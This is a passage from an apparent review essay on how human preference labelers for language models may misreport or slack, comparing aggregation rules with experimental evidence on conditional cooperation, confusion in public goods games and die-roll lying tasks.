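In theory, picking labelers at random can also cause very large losses, because a majority with a weak preference can override a minority with a strong one. Wojtowicz and colleagues find limited losses in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The losses that Kleine Buening and colleagues prove are worst cases, so the two results are consistent. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models two parties who repeatedly curate a model's output, and shows that neither party can gain by lying about its preferences. Whether strategic labelers are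 a problem therefore depends heavily on how the developer combines their judgments.

### Weights that follow accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, keep the mean but change each labeler's weight over time. In every round, labelers report the probability that one answer is better than another. The developer releases the model, observes which answers customers actually prefer, and updates the weights:

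$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i\left(1-\alpha \cdot \text{average of }(\text{report}-\text{outcome})^2\right)$$

The outcome is 1 if customers prefer the answer and 0 if they don't, and α sets how fast weights fall. Suppose a labeler believes there is a 70 percent chance that customers will prefer an answer. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while exaggerating to 1 gives 0.30. With α at 0.1, an honest labeler would have about 1.6 times the weight of an equally well-informed exaggerator after 50 rounds like this. The labeler's best report doesn't depend on what the other labelers report.

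Hao and Duan prove that the system's average error approaches that of the most accurate labeler as the rounds go on, which doesn't happen with an equally weighted mean. They also reject the median because, in their model, labelers want the system to use their own report, so under a median they all converge on some arbitrary number.

Hao and Duan's labelers want influence for its own sake, whereas Chloe wants a particular model. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real strategic labelers care about what the finished model does. Hao and Duan also assume that each labeler expects customers to share their preference. A labeler who knows their tastes are unusual would have to choose between reporting those tastes and keeping their weight.

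*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) applies a later version of the method to questions that someone can check afterwards, such as whether a road was congested, which pavement sensors record. The method suits such questions well, but no sensor can show which of two pieces of sleep advice is better. Other researchers, including Sun, Chen and colleagues in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2025), use payments to discourage misreporting.

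### Whether labelers are in a position to steer

The argument that labelers misreport to steer the model assumes that they have views to promote. A labeler who makes up an answer on the spot has little reason to lie to promote it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many recorded judgments are not settled preferences. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

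Paid labelers may also have no stake in the model, and developers may not ask them for their own preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that developers differ greatly in how they select and instruct labelers. A contractor who applies a company's written guidelines is judging how well each answer fits those guidelines. The theory fits users and volunteers better, especially on political or moral questions where they care how a chatbot answers.

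Labelers usually know little about how developers combine their judgments. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), annotators become strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule". Labelers also can't see one another's choices, which seems to make them less likely to manipulate. In *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, Kube and Puppe (2008) had groups of three people rank four options, with points for each rank. One member of each group knew what the other two preferred. Only 11 to 17 percent of these informed members cast the vote that would have won them their favorite option if the others voted honestly. When they could see the others' actual votes, about half of those who could gain by manipulating did so.

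But some manipulations require much less knowledge. When ratings on a limited scale are averaged, a labeler only has to know whether their own view is above or below the average. Someone who finds chatbots too wordy may feel sure that most labelers like long answers, and that belief is enough to make them choose the short answer every time.

One labeler's influence is usually tiny. If Chloe is one of 1,000 labelers rating on a scale from 0 to 10 and reports 10 instead of her honest 8, she moves the mean by 0.002. The chatbot dataset that Wojtowicz and colleagues use has 2,387 annotators. But a false answer takes no longer to give than an honest one, so lying, unlike careful reading, can be worthwhile for almost any gain if the labeler doesn't mind lying and doesn't expect to be caught. And if a hundred labelers did what Chloe did, they would move the mean by 0.2. Strategic misreporting is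 therefore most plausible in small projects and among organized groups, and least plausible for a single contractor on a large project.

### How this differs from conditional cooperation

Conditional cooperators and strategic labelers both respond to what they believe about others, but for different reasons. A conditional cooperator who hears that others are dishonest may feel that it is unfair to have to stay honest, or that the norm no longer holds. A strategic labeler cares only about how the others' reports affect the result.

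The two motives predict different behavior when the others exaggerate in the direction a labeler favors. If Chloe expects Ben to report 9 instead of 5, her best report falls from 17 to 13, because his exaggeration moves the mean toward the score she wants. If she were reacting to a broken norm, his dishonesty would make her more willing to lie, even though it helps her. Switching from the mean to the median would also separate the motives. It removes the strategic reason to lie, but a labeler who lies because everyone else does would still have a reason to.

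Kube and Puppe tested one kind of fairness by changing which option paid all three voters equally. This did not significantly affect how often informed voters manipulated the result, but seeing the others' votes had a large effect. Kube and Puppe caution that some people may have voted honestly because they didn't want to take money from the others, or because they liked being sincere. Liu and colleagues contrast Hao and Duan's labelers, who misreport to steer the result, with their own, who answer at random to save effort. Using a median gives labelers who answer at random no reason to read what they label, because they aren't trying to steer the model.

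## Public goods experiments: who contributes, and on what beliefs

Someone who gives little to a common pot may be selfish, or may be willing to give but expect little from others. The contribution alone doesn't show which, just as a careless batch of labels doesn't show whether the labeler is lazy or discouraged. Experimenters studying conditional cooperation therefore have to measure willingness to give and expectations of others separately.

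### Asking for a contribution at every level

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) used the strategy method in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* They asked people to state in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others.

The 44 participants, students in Zurich, played the linear public goods game in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and the marginal per capita return was 0.4. They had to answer ten questions about the payoffs correctly before making two decisions. First, they chose an ordinary contribution between 0 and 20 tokens. They also filled in a 21-row table with how much they would contribute for each average contribution the other three might make, rounded to a whole token.

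Either decision could affect a participant's earnings, because at the end a participant rolled a four-sided die to pick one member of each group, who then contributed according to their own table. The other three contributed their ordinary amounts. Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth member's table had a 5 in the row for 6. The pot would hold 23 tokens and pay each member 9.2. The fourth member would keep 15 tokens and earn 24.2, but would have earned 27.2 with a 0 in that row. A player who wants only money should therefore enter 0 in all 21 rows. The students knew they would play only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation by entering generous numbers.

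Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, whose entries rose with the average contribution of the others. Thirteen were free riders, who entered 0 in every row. Six had a hump-shaped pattern, roughly matching the others up to about 10 tokens and then giving less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and 12 percent of the entries in this group were higher than what the others gave. Fischbacher and colleagues describe this as conditional cooperation "with a self-serving bias".

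### How common each type is

Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional Cooperation: Review and Refinement*, combined 17 replications of the procedure, with more than 7,000 individual observations. The studies had not always defined the types the same way, so they applied one set of rules to all of them. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave a fixed positive amount whatever the others did.

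Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) classified 140 students in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, the largest of the Zurich studies described here, and found slightly more conditional cooperators and fewer free riders than in 2001. Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation: Type stability across games*, used the procedure with 232 experienced Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who resemble paid labelers more closely than Swiss students do. Nearly four in five of these workers were conditional cooperators.

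The table compares these results with those of two other studies discussed below.

| Study | Participants | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Hump-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 44 students, Zurich | 50% | 30% | 14% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter | 140 students, Zurich | 55% | 23% | 12% |
| Eichenseer and Moser | 232 Mechanical Turk workers, US | 79% | 14% | 3% |
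| *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) | 265 unpaid online respondents, Hungary | 80% | 7% | 1% |
| *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) | About 2,600 players, Honduran villages | 48% | 8.5% | 3% |

The shares aren't fully comparable because the studies sorted people by different rules. The Honduran study classified players by how they responded to their peers over repeated rounds, not by a table of stated contributions. Actual play is less regular than stated contributions, which may be why 40 percent of the Honduran players fitted no type.

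The label "conditional cooperator" also covers different kinds of people. Someone who gives 1 token when the others give 10, and 2 when they give 20, can qualify because the amounts rise together. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* argues that a person who always gives less than the others shouldn't be called a cooperator. Under its stricter rules, 43 percent of the Hungarian respondents matched the others exactly and another 17 percent always gave at least as much. About 14 percent were "conditional free riders", who gave more when the others did but never more than the others' average. Generous answers cost these respondents nothing because they had no money at stake.

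Whether someone appears to be a conditional cooperator also depends on the game. Eichenseer and Moser's workers also played a two-person game in which one player chose to send or keep, and the other could respond by sending or keeping. Each earned 20 points if both sent and 10 if both kept. If only one sent, that player earned nothing and the other earned 30. In this game, 34 percent of the workers kept regardless of what the first player did, while 14 percent were free riders in the public goods game. Of the 78 workers who always kept, 44 counted as conditional cooperators in the public goods game. Eichenseer and Moser suggest that some people may look cooperative in the public goods game because they don't fully understand it. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2024) conclude from later experiments that conditional cooperation is not a fixed trait and depends on how a game's incentives interact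 with people's concern for others.

Hump-shaped players are less common, but they could matter for labeling because they put in less effort when others are already doing enough. Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, put their share at about 10 percent across samples and used simulations to look for conditions that favor them. They did well in medium-sized groups where the benefit jumps once enough people contribute, as when a hunt succeeds only if enough hunters take part. In one such setting with groups of 12, they made up 56 percent of the population and unconditional cooperators 23 percent. Both types survived because a group of only hump-shaped players contributes just too little to trigger the jump, and one unconditional cooperator is enough to make up the difference. The simulations show how such behavior could persist, but not why people in laboratories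 adopt it. A labeler might similarly put in less effort after deciding that a dataset already has enough careful judgments.

### Measuring beliefs round by round

The strategy method shows what people would give if they knew how much the others gave. To find out what people give when they have to guess, Fischbacher and Gächter had 140 students both fill in the strategy method's table and play ten ordinary rounds. Half of the sessions began with the table and half with the ordinary rounds. The computer formed new groups of four at random each round, so players had little reason to give more in the hope that the same people would give more later.

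In each round, the students chose a contribution and estimated the average contribution of the other three. They earned three extra points for an exact estimate, two if they were one token off, and one if they were two off. Fischbacher and Gächter kept this reward small so that students wouldn't use their estimates as insurance against a bad result in the game. After each round, the students learned their group's total contribution.

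Average contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 tokens per round. The students' beliefs about one another's contributions also fell in all six sessions, and were almost always slightly higher than the actual contributions.

Their beliefs followed a simple pattern. If B is a student's belief about the others' average and C is what the others actually gave, then the best-fitting rule was

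$$B_t = 0.118 + 0.569\,B_{t-1} + 0.415\,C_{t-1}$$

Students moved their expectations roughly two fifths of the way toward what the others had just given. A student who expected 10 tokens and saw the others give 5 would expect about 7.9 in the next round.

Fischbacher and Gächter then used the tables to predict contributions. If a student believed that the others would give 10, and the student's table had a 6 in that row, the prediction was 6. Had the tables captured everything, these predictions would have matched the contributions and beliefs would have added nothing. But beliefs had a large weight of their own. Leaving out the 10 percent of students who fitted no type, the rule was

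$$\text{contribution} = -0.318 + 0.443 \times \text{prediction} + 0.545 \times \text{belief}$$

The student in the example would give about 7.8 tokens, nearly two more than the table predicted. So people responded more to one another in actual play than in their tables, especially in the first five rounds, when the weight on beliefs was 0.58, compared with 0.38 in the last five. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some students gave extra early on to encourage the others, even though the groups kept changing.

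The tables predicted individual students' play only moderately well. The correlation between how strongly a student's contributions depended on others' contributions in the table and how strongly they did in play was 0.39. Although 23 percent of the students had entered 0 in every row, only 14 percent gave nothing in all ten rounds.

The weight of 0.545 on beliefs also doesn't prove that beliefs caused the contributions. A student who feels generous may assume that others do too, in which case generosity produces the belief. The tables avoid this problem because each student responds to every possible average, so the student's own expectations can't explain why the entries differ from row to row. The two kinds of evidence agree on the direction of the effect, which makes it more likely that beliefs do influence contributions, but the exact weight may partly reflect people's tendency to judge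 others by themselves.

### Why contributions decline

Contributions could fall because people grow more pessimistic for no particular reason, or because they want to give less than others do. Fischbacher and Gächter compared these explanations by simulating players who started with the students' actual contributions and beliefs.

When the simulated players formed beliefs by the rule estimated from the students and gave exactly what they expected from others, contributions stayed close to 8 tokens, because beliefs fell only if contributions fell first. When the players used the students' own tables as well as their beliefs, contributions declined almost exactly as they had in the experiment. If these players also expected others to repeat the last round's contributions exactly, the decline was much faster than in the experiment. The students' slowness to change their beliefs had kept contributions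 up for longer.

In a further simulation, every player followed the same average contribution table, giving 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 times the others' average contribution. If each player expects the others to repeat their last contribution, an average of 8 tokens falls to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, even though no player is a free rider. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that contributions fall because most people only partly match what others give, and that free riders only speed up the decline.

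The simulations support the claim that contributions can decline without free riders, but they show less clearly how much of the decline free riders cause. The average table includes the free riders' zeros, which lower it. Without those zeros, the line implies that the remaining students would give about 5.7 tokens when others give 8, or 71 percent as much. Contributions would still decline, but when 23 percent of a group gives nothing and the rest fall short by 29 percent, free riding and the shortfall contribute similar amounts to the decline.

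A simpler example separates the two causes. Suppose that three quarters of a group give 90 percent of the previous round's average contribution, and the other quarter give nothing. Each round's average is then 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5 percent, of the one before. The table starts with people contributing an average of 60 percent of their money.

| Group | Next round | Round after | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
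| One quarter free riders, the rest give 90% of the last average | 41% | 27% | 18% |
| No free riders, everyone gives 90% of the last average | 54% | 49% | 44% |
| One quarter free riders, the rest match the last average exactly | 45% | 34% | 25% |

Most people in the first group are willing to give nearly as much as the others, but after three rounds the group gives less than a third of what it gave at the start.

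People may also become less willing to match others as they gain experience. The Zurich results suggest that they don't, since students who filled in the table after ten rounds had about the same mix of patterns as those who filled it in beforehand. But *The stability of conditional cooperation* (2020) reports less stable behavior in a similar game. In each of ten rounds, its participants stated how they would respond to a low, medium or high contribution. At the start, 67 percent were conditional cooperators and 22 percent always chose the low contribution. Only 26 percent kept the same strategy throughout, and earnings fell as people switched to less cooperative strategies. If this is typical, correcting people's beliefs after a run of bad experiences might not fully restore their contributions.

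*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* reports on public goods games in 134 Honduran villages, where some groups settled on a path of lasting high contributions and others on a path of lasting low ones, so decline isn't inevitable. Free riders made up 26 percent of the players on the low path and were essentially absent from the high path. This is partly true by definition, since someone who never gives can hardly be on a high path. But players also raised or lowered their contributions in response to what their peers had just given, which would help sustain either path.

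### When people can't see what others gave

In all of these accounts, people learn what the others contributed. In *Self-Biased Conditional Cooperation* (2009), Neugebauer and colleagues tested whether this matters by running the game with and without that information. Contributions declined when players saw what the others had given, but declined little when they didn't.

The simplified group gives the same result. Suppose its members initially expect an average contribution of 60 percent, and three quarters of them give 90 percent of what they expect. If their beliefs move two fifths of the way toward the contributions they see each round, as in Zurich, the average contribution falls from 41 percent to 35 and then 31. If they don't see any contributions, they have no reason to stop expecting 60 percent, and the average stays at 41 percent.

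Labelers seldom learn how carefully the others work, so their effort is unlikely to spiral downward in the same way as contributions in laboratory experiments. Their initial beliefs about each other may persist. A labeler who wrongly thinks that everyone else clicks at random, or that everyone else reads every word, won't discover the mistake by labeling more pairs.

The Zurich students usually expected more than the others gave, so accurate information tended to disappoint them. If labelers are also too optimistic about one another, a developer who gives them accurate figures on the quality of the work could make them less careful, but if they are too pessimistic, the same figures could make them more careful. The information that already reaches labelers may be misleading, since workers are more likely to post online about colleagues who cheat than about colleagues who read carefully.

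### What kept contributions up

The best-known remedy is to let players punish one another. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had people play ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the punishment rounds, players saw what each member had contributed and could pay to reduce another member's earnings. Ten groups kept the same members throughout, and 18 changed members at random every round. Players punished free riders heavily, even in the changing groups, where they had little prospect of benefiting later. Contributions rose sharply, and in the groups that stayed together they came close to the maximum.

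Punishment deters free riders and reassures conditional cooperators. A player who knows that free riders are punished can expect the others to contribute, and so has more reason to do the same. But punishment requires players to see who gave what, and labelers rarely see one another's work. A developer who checks labels and dismisses careless workers can supply some of the deterrence. Other labelers will feel reassured only if they know about the checks and believe the checks work.

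Chaudhuri's survey *Sustaining Cooperation in Laboratory Public Goods Experiments* (2011) lists remedies that don't involve taking anyone's money: expressions of disapproval, advice from earlier players, and grouping cooperative people together. Fischbacher and Gächter also mention rewards, taxes and subsidies, and letting players talk to one another.

Grouping works by changing whom people respond to. In an earlier version of their paper, Fischbacher and Gächter (2008) cite four experiments that matched contributors with contributors and free riders with free riders. Contributions largely stopped declining in the groups without free riders. In the simplified group, removing the free riders raises the third-round average from 18 percent to 44 percent, even though nobody becomes more generous. A developer could similarly put labelers who pass quality checks on a separate project. Players in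 a laboratory can see the higher contributions, but labelers' beliefs would change only if the developer explained how it had chosen the team.

Advice can change beliefs more directly. In experiments by Chaudhuri and colleagues, players who had finished the game left written advice for the next group. Most of it urged generous giving. Contributions were highest when everyone in the new group knew that they had all received the same advice. Those players became more optimistic about what the others would do. Private encouragement had less effect, since a player who receives it doesn't learn what the others have been told.

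## What the laboratory pattern measures and how far it carries

The strategy method shows that many people give more when others give more, but not why. Some players may want to be fair, while others may have misunderstood the rules and think that matching other players' contributions earns them the most money. If misunderstanding is common, we can infer less from the experiments about labelers, who can see that skipping an answer saves time.

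### Playing with computers

Experimenters can rule out concern for other players by replacing them with computers, as Houser and Kurzban (2002) did in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people playing with computers divided into the same types as people playing with humans, even though their contributions to the computer groups benefited nobody else. People who misunderstood how to earn the most tended to contribute more, and the usual control questions didn't guarantee that participants understood.

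*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports a much larger test in Lausanne. Each of 845 participants filled in the contribution table twice, once for a group of humans and once for a group of computers. The instructions said the computers would contribute at random, and participants had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were playing only with computers.

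Across all the rows, participants gave an average of 34 percent of their money with humans and 30 percent with computers. Of the 638 people who were conditional cooperators with humans, 550 were also conditional cooperators with computers. Only 61 people, or 7 percent of the sample, gave conditionally to humans and nothing to computers, which is what we would expect of someone who understood the game and cared about fairness. Sixty-four participants saw tables with a 0 already entered in every row, and 58 percent of them still changed the entries to give the computers more when the computers gave more.

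Confusion is one possible explanation, but people may also be so used to cooperating that they do it even when nobody benefits, or they may treat computers as if they were people. In the two-player game in *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* (2023), participants behaved much the same toward a computer as toward a human, but acted selfishly more often against a roulette wheel. However, those participants knew nothing about how the computer made its choices, while the Lausanne participants knew that theirs chose at random.

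The confusion objection also provides another explanation for why contributions decline over repeated rounds. Players usually see what the others gave and what they earned themselves, so they could be reacting to stingy partners or learning that they earn more by keeping their money. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) separated the two kinds of information in a game with 616 people. Information about earnings drove the decline, and information about the others had little effect. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West) reached a similar conclusion from 237 published games.

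Estimates vary widely on how much of the decline comes from confusion wearing off. In Houser and Kurzban's results, all of it did. In another experiment, players lacked the information they needed to work out the game, and what they learned while still confused accounted for 41 percent of the usual change in contributions. The experimenters regarded 41 percent as a lower bound and Houser and Kurzban's figure as an upper bound.

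Labelers could learn this way without seeing one another's work. A contractor who skims a few comparisons and still gets paid learns that the pay doesn't depend on being careful. Their effort would then fall over time, as contributions do in the laboratory, even if they never thought about the other labelers.

### Attempts to remove the confusion

If confusion produces the pattern, a clear explanation of the game should weaken it. In an experiment with 93 students in Munich, about half read an extra paragraph explaining that giving nothing would earn them the most, whatever the others did. Conditional cooperators made up 67 percent of this group and 60 percent of the students who read only the standard instructions.

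This result counts against the confusion explanation, but the experiment was small. Over ten rounds of ordinary play, the students who read the extra explanatory paragraph gave 7.5 points on average and the others gave 9.1. A simple comparison of the two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 3.4 points or more. The extra paragraph also didn't significantly improve answers to the control questions, so it may not have cleared up much confusion.

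Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants more training before they played. After this training, people gave more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of types differed significantly between the two settings. They concluded that concern for others has a crucial role when people play with humans, and suggested that social norms might explain why people also gave to computers.

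Two critical letters followed. The first, *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024), pointed out that the result depended on how the experimenters measured understanding. Wang and colleagues had asked how much a player should give to earn the most if the others had given 30 units in total. By this measure, only 2.5 percent of participants in one experiment and 4 percent in the other misunderstood the game. But in the second experiment, 74 percent wrongly answered the 2016 study's question of whether the contribution that earns the most depends on what the others give. They had all passed a quiz on the game's incentives first.

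The 2016 question and Wang and colleagues' question can detect different mistakes, although Wang and colleagues considered the 2016 question not directly relevant to whether people misunderstood the game. Someone might know that giving nothing is best when the others have given 30 units, yet think another amount would be best if the others had given less. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some participants may also have thought their contribution could influence the others in the same round. They cite a study of 2,042 people in which about 40 percent got a question like Wang and colleagues' wrong, again after passing a quiz.

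Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected in the second letter, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary training, so it isn't clear that the extra training reduced confusion. They also noted that participants still gave substantial amounts to computers, and that measured confusion depends on how the game is described, for example when players take from a common pot instead of giving to it.

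In *Reply to Strømland et al.* (2024) and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* (2024), Wang and colleagues argued that experimenters should minimize confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. That is sensible advice for new experiments. But training new participants doesn't show how many people understood the game in the older experiments, which produced most estimates of how common conditional cooperators are.

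We can't find out by repeating the older experiments either. Critics argued in 2025 that replicating a study without suitable controls can entrench a wrong conclusion. If people fill in the table conditionally because they misread the game, every replication that uses the same table will produce the same misleading result.

### What people may be responding to

In another experiment, researchers tried to measure several possible motives by removing them one at a time. Participants played in groups of four and filled in a contribution table for each version of the game. The first version worked like the standard strategy method. In the second, the other members' contributions were copied from people outside the group, which removed reciprocity because the other members hadn't chosen how much to give. In the third, a computer drew the contributions at random, so there was no human behavior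 to conform to. In the last, the rows of the table listed averages of random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution, which removed the motive to avoid earning more or less than the others.

Participants still gave more in the last version when the random numbers were higher. Confusion and anchoring (the tendency to choose amounts close to whatever number is on the screen) accounted for about two thirds of the conditional pattern. Dislike of unequal earnings accounted for about a quarter, conformity for about a tenth and reciprocity for almost none. When different people played the first and last versions, confusion and anchoring accounted for 59 percent, or 45 percent among participants who understood the instructions well. In every version, the other group members were real people who benefited from contributions, so these results don't depend on how people think about computers.

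These motives would have different effects on a labeling project. A labeler who dislikes unequal outcomes may resent reading carefully while others skim for the same pay. A labeler who conforms may copy what other labelers usually do, even those on a different project. Anchoring could make a labeler read longer after seeing a message that others spend four minutes on each comparison, even if the figure were made up.

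*The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) found evidence that some people match others knowingly. The study focused on the quarter of participants who matched the others' average almost exactly in the standard game, and examined what they did when the payoffs changed.

In one of the new games, a player earned the most by giving 7 tokens, whatever the others gave. If the other three each give 3, a player who matches them earns 16.19 pounds. Giving 7 instead would earn the player 16.67 pounds and add 1.60 pounds to what each of the others earns, so matching leaves everyone worse off. If the other three each give 12, a player who matches them earns 75 pence less than by giving 7, but each of the others earns 2 pounds more.

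People who had misunderstood the game, or who matched out of habit, should match others' contributions whether or not doing so raised the group's total earnings. Most of the strong matchers matched only when it raised the total, and otherwise gave the amount that earned them the most. They did much the same in two further games where the most profitable contribution rose or fell with the others' contributions. Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that these people understood the incentives and were following a social norm of cooperation. We learn less from this about people who only partly match others, who also count as conditional cooperators under the usual definition.

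So some conditional cooperation is deliberate, but we can't treat everyone who fills in the table conditionally as someone who wants to be fair. The shares of about half to four fifths in the earlier studies probably overstate how many people want to be fair. The evidence that people contribute more when they expect others to contribute more is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of why they do.

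Confused players in the laboratory game often think that their best contribution depends on what the others give. This belief is false in the linear game, but it may be reasonable on a labeling project, where it can be true if the developer gives all labels equal weight.

### Very large groups with tiny returns

The standard game has four players and a return of 0.4 per unit contributed, while the earlier labeling example had 1,000 people and a return of 0.004. Contributions might collapse when each one makes so little difference. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues tested this in *Public-good experiments with large groups* (2012) by linking laboratories at four German universities over the internet and running the game with groups of 60 and 100.

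Group size made almost no difference, and people gave considerable amounts even when the return was very low. In a later paper, *Public good provision by large groups* (2019), Weimann and colleagues again found that large groups provided a public good in the same way as small ones. But small changes in the return strongly affected contributions in the large groups.

Weimann and colleagues explain this by how obvious the advantages of mutual cooperation are to the players. They measure this as the distance between the actual return and the lowest return at which contributing benefits the group, which is one divided by the number of members. In a group of four with a return of 0.4, the distance is 0.4 − 0.25, or 0.15. In a group of 100, doubling the return from 0.02 to 0.04 triples the distance from 0.01 to 0.03. In a follow-up with 5,220 participants, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and Heinrich found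 that first-round contributions rose with this distance, and that the effect carried over to later rounds.

In *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016) tested the effect of group size with 1,110 people from the general population. Larger groups did slightly better, with efficiency rising by 10 percent when group size increased from 10 to 100. The improvement came from contributors giving more and developed over repeated rounds.

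These results are evidence against the idea that people necessarily stop caring when a project is large. But the distance in the example with 1,000 labelers is only 0.003, so if Weimann and colleagues' explanation is right, contributions would be low there unless someone made the shared benefit obvious. Players in the laboratory also know the exact return, while a labeler can only guess how much one careful comparison improves a model. The results apply more to volunteers and users than to paid contractors, who receive little of the benefit.

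### When a higher return makes no difference

If people contribute because they weigh the cost against the benefit to the group, doubling the benefit should make them give more. In earlier experiments with repeated rounds, large increases in the benefit raised first-round contributions by 17 to 30 percentage points. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (Struwe, Blanco and Walker, 2024) tested whether this also happens when people decide only once.

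The 952 participants in their main study were students in Austria and members of the British public recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They played in groups of four and contributed between 40 and 50 percent of their money on average. When the return was 0.8 instead of 0.4 and everyone started with the same amount of money, contributions were 0.7 percentage points lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.4 points lower to 5.0 points higher. Participants' expectations of the others didn't change significantly either.

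But those expectations strongly predicted what people gave. For each extra percentage point they expected from the others, participants gave between 0.63 and 1.03 points more, depending on the sample, and the relationship was about equally strong at both returns. Struwe and colleagues suggest that a higher return may raise contributions only if it also makes people expect more from others. They also point out that nobody can encourage future cooperation when people decide only once. As in the Zurich experiments, the correlation doesn't prove that expectations caused the contributions.

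Confusion could also explain the missing effect, since people who misunderstand the payoffs may not respond when the payoffs change. Only 2.8 percent of participants said they hadn't fully understood the task, but Strømland and colleagues' letter shows that people can pass a quiz and still misunderstand the game. On the other hand, participants who said they wanted to increase everyone's welfare gave more, and those who said they mistrusted the others gave less.

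A second study more closely resembled the situation of labelers whose work benefits a wider public. Each group had four people who could contribute and four who benefited but couldn't. Again, doubling the return had no detectable effect on contributions. In one version, the beneficiaries could spend their own money to raise the return, and 62 of 80 groups of beneficiaries paid enough to raise it to the maximum. The contributors still didn't give significantly more.

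Labeling is a repeated game because each labeler makes thousands of decisions. But labelers who can't see one another's work can't encourage others by setting an example, which is the main advantage of repetition in Struwe and colleagues' account. Telling them that the model is valuable to many people might therefore have little effect unless it also changed what they expected of one another. This prediction comes from games with returns of 0.4 and 0.8, and it may not hold when a labeler's own return is close to zero.

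### When the quality of the result is unclear

Players in most public goods games know the exact return on a contribution. Butera and List (2017), in *An Economic Approach to Alleviate the Crises of Confidence in Science*, made that return uncertain. 160 people played in groups of four, with 10 tokens to divide in each round. Some knew the return, while others saw only a noisy signal of it, which could be wrong by up to 0.1 or up to 0.2. After each round, players learned their own earnings but not what the others had given.

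A player who knows the return can work out the others' total contribution. Suppose someone gives 5 tokens, keeps 5 and earns 13.25. If the return is 0.55, the pot held 15 tokens and the others gave 10. But if the player knows only that the return is 0.45, 0.55 or 0.65, the others might have given about 8, 10 or 13. Low earnings could then mean that the others gave little or that the public good was worth little. Butera and List argued that this doubt makes conditional cooperators more tolerant.

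Their results seemed to support the idea. When the return was 0.95 and players knew it, average contributions fell from 68 percent in the first round to 50 percent in the eighth. With the smaller amount of noise, they fell only from 76 to 72 percent. Across the experiment, noise roughly halved the rate of decline.

Butera and List thought the finding was surprising enough to need checking, so they promised not to submit it to a journal and invited other researchers to repeat the experiment. *A New Mechanism to Alleviate the Crises of Confidence in Science* (Butera, Grossman and colleagues, 2020) reports three replications, each with another 160 people. Noise did not significantly slow the decline in any of them, and its effect on average contributions varied widely between laboratories. The table shows this effect for the smaller amount of noise, in percentage points of the players' money.

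| Laboratory | True return of 0.25 | True return of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia State (original) | +4.1 | +7.4 |
| Lyon | −1.6 | −12.9 |
| George Mason | +8.4 | +14.6 |
| Monash | +11.6 | +1.3 |

Butera and colleagues also calculated how confident a reader should be in the original claim that uncertainty increases cooperation. Someone who initially gave the claim a 10 percent chance of being true should have raised this to 53 percent after the first study. After the three failed replications, only someone who initially gave it at least a 50 percent chance should still think it more likely true than false. Butera and colleagues conclude that this kind of uncertainty probably has a limited effect on cooperation.

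A more recent experiment found more cooperation when chance affected the return, with little or no decline over time, so some forms of uncertainty may still affect cooperation. Labelers face more uncertainty than the players in either experiment, since they may never learn how good the finished model is or how much their own work improved it. A developer shouldn't count on that uncertainty to keep labelers careful.

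## Experiments on lying when others are thought to lie

Public goods games measure what people give up for a group, so contributions are a fair stand-in for care. The games show less about honesty, because a player can give nothing without lying. To study honesty, experimenters give participants a private chance to lie for money. Some also measure what participants believe about others, or tell them how often others lied.

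### How a die roll reveals lying

The standard task comes from Föllmi-Heusi and Fischbacher. As *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* describes it, participants rolled a die in private and reported the number. They earned that many units of money, except that a six earned nothing. Nobody can prove that a particular person who reported a five was lying. But a fair die lands on five about one time in six, so if a third of a large group reports a five, some of them are almost certainly lying.

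We can also estimate how many. Suppose that a share λ of the group reports a five whatever they roll, and that everyone else is honest. If π is the share of reports that are fives, then

$$\pi = \lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{6}, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = \frac{6}{5}\left(\pi - \frac{1}{6}\right)$$

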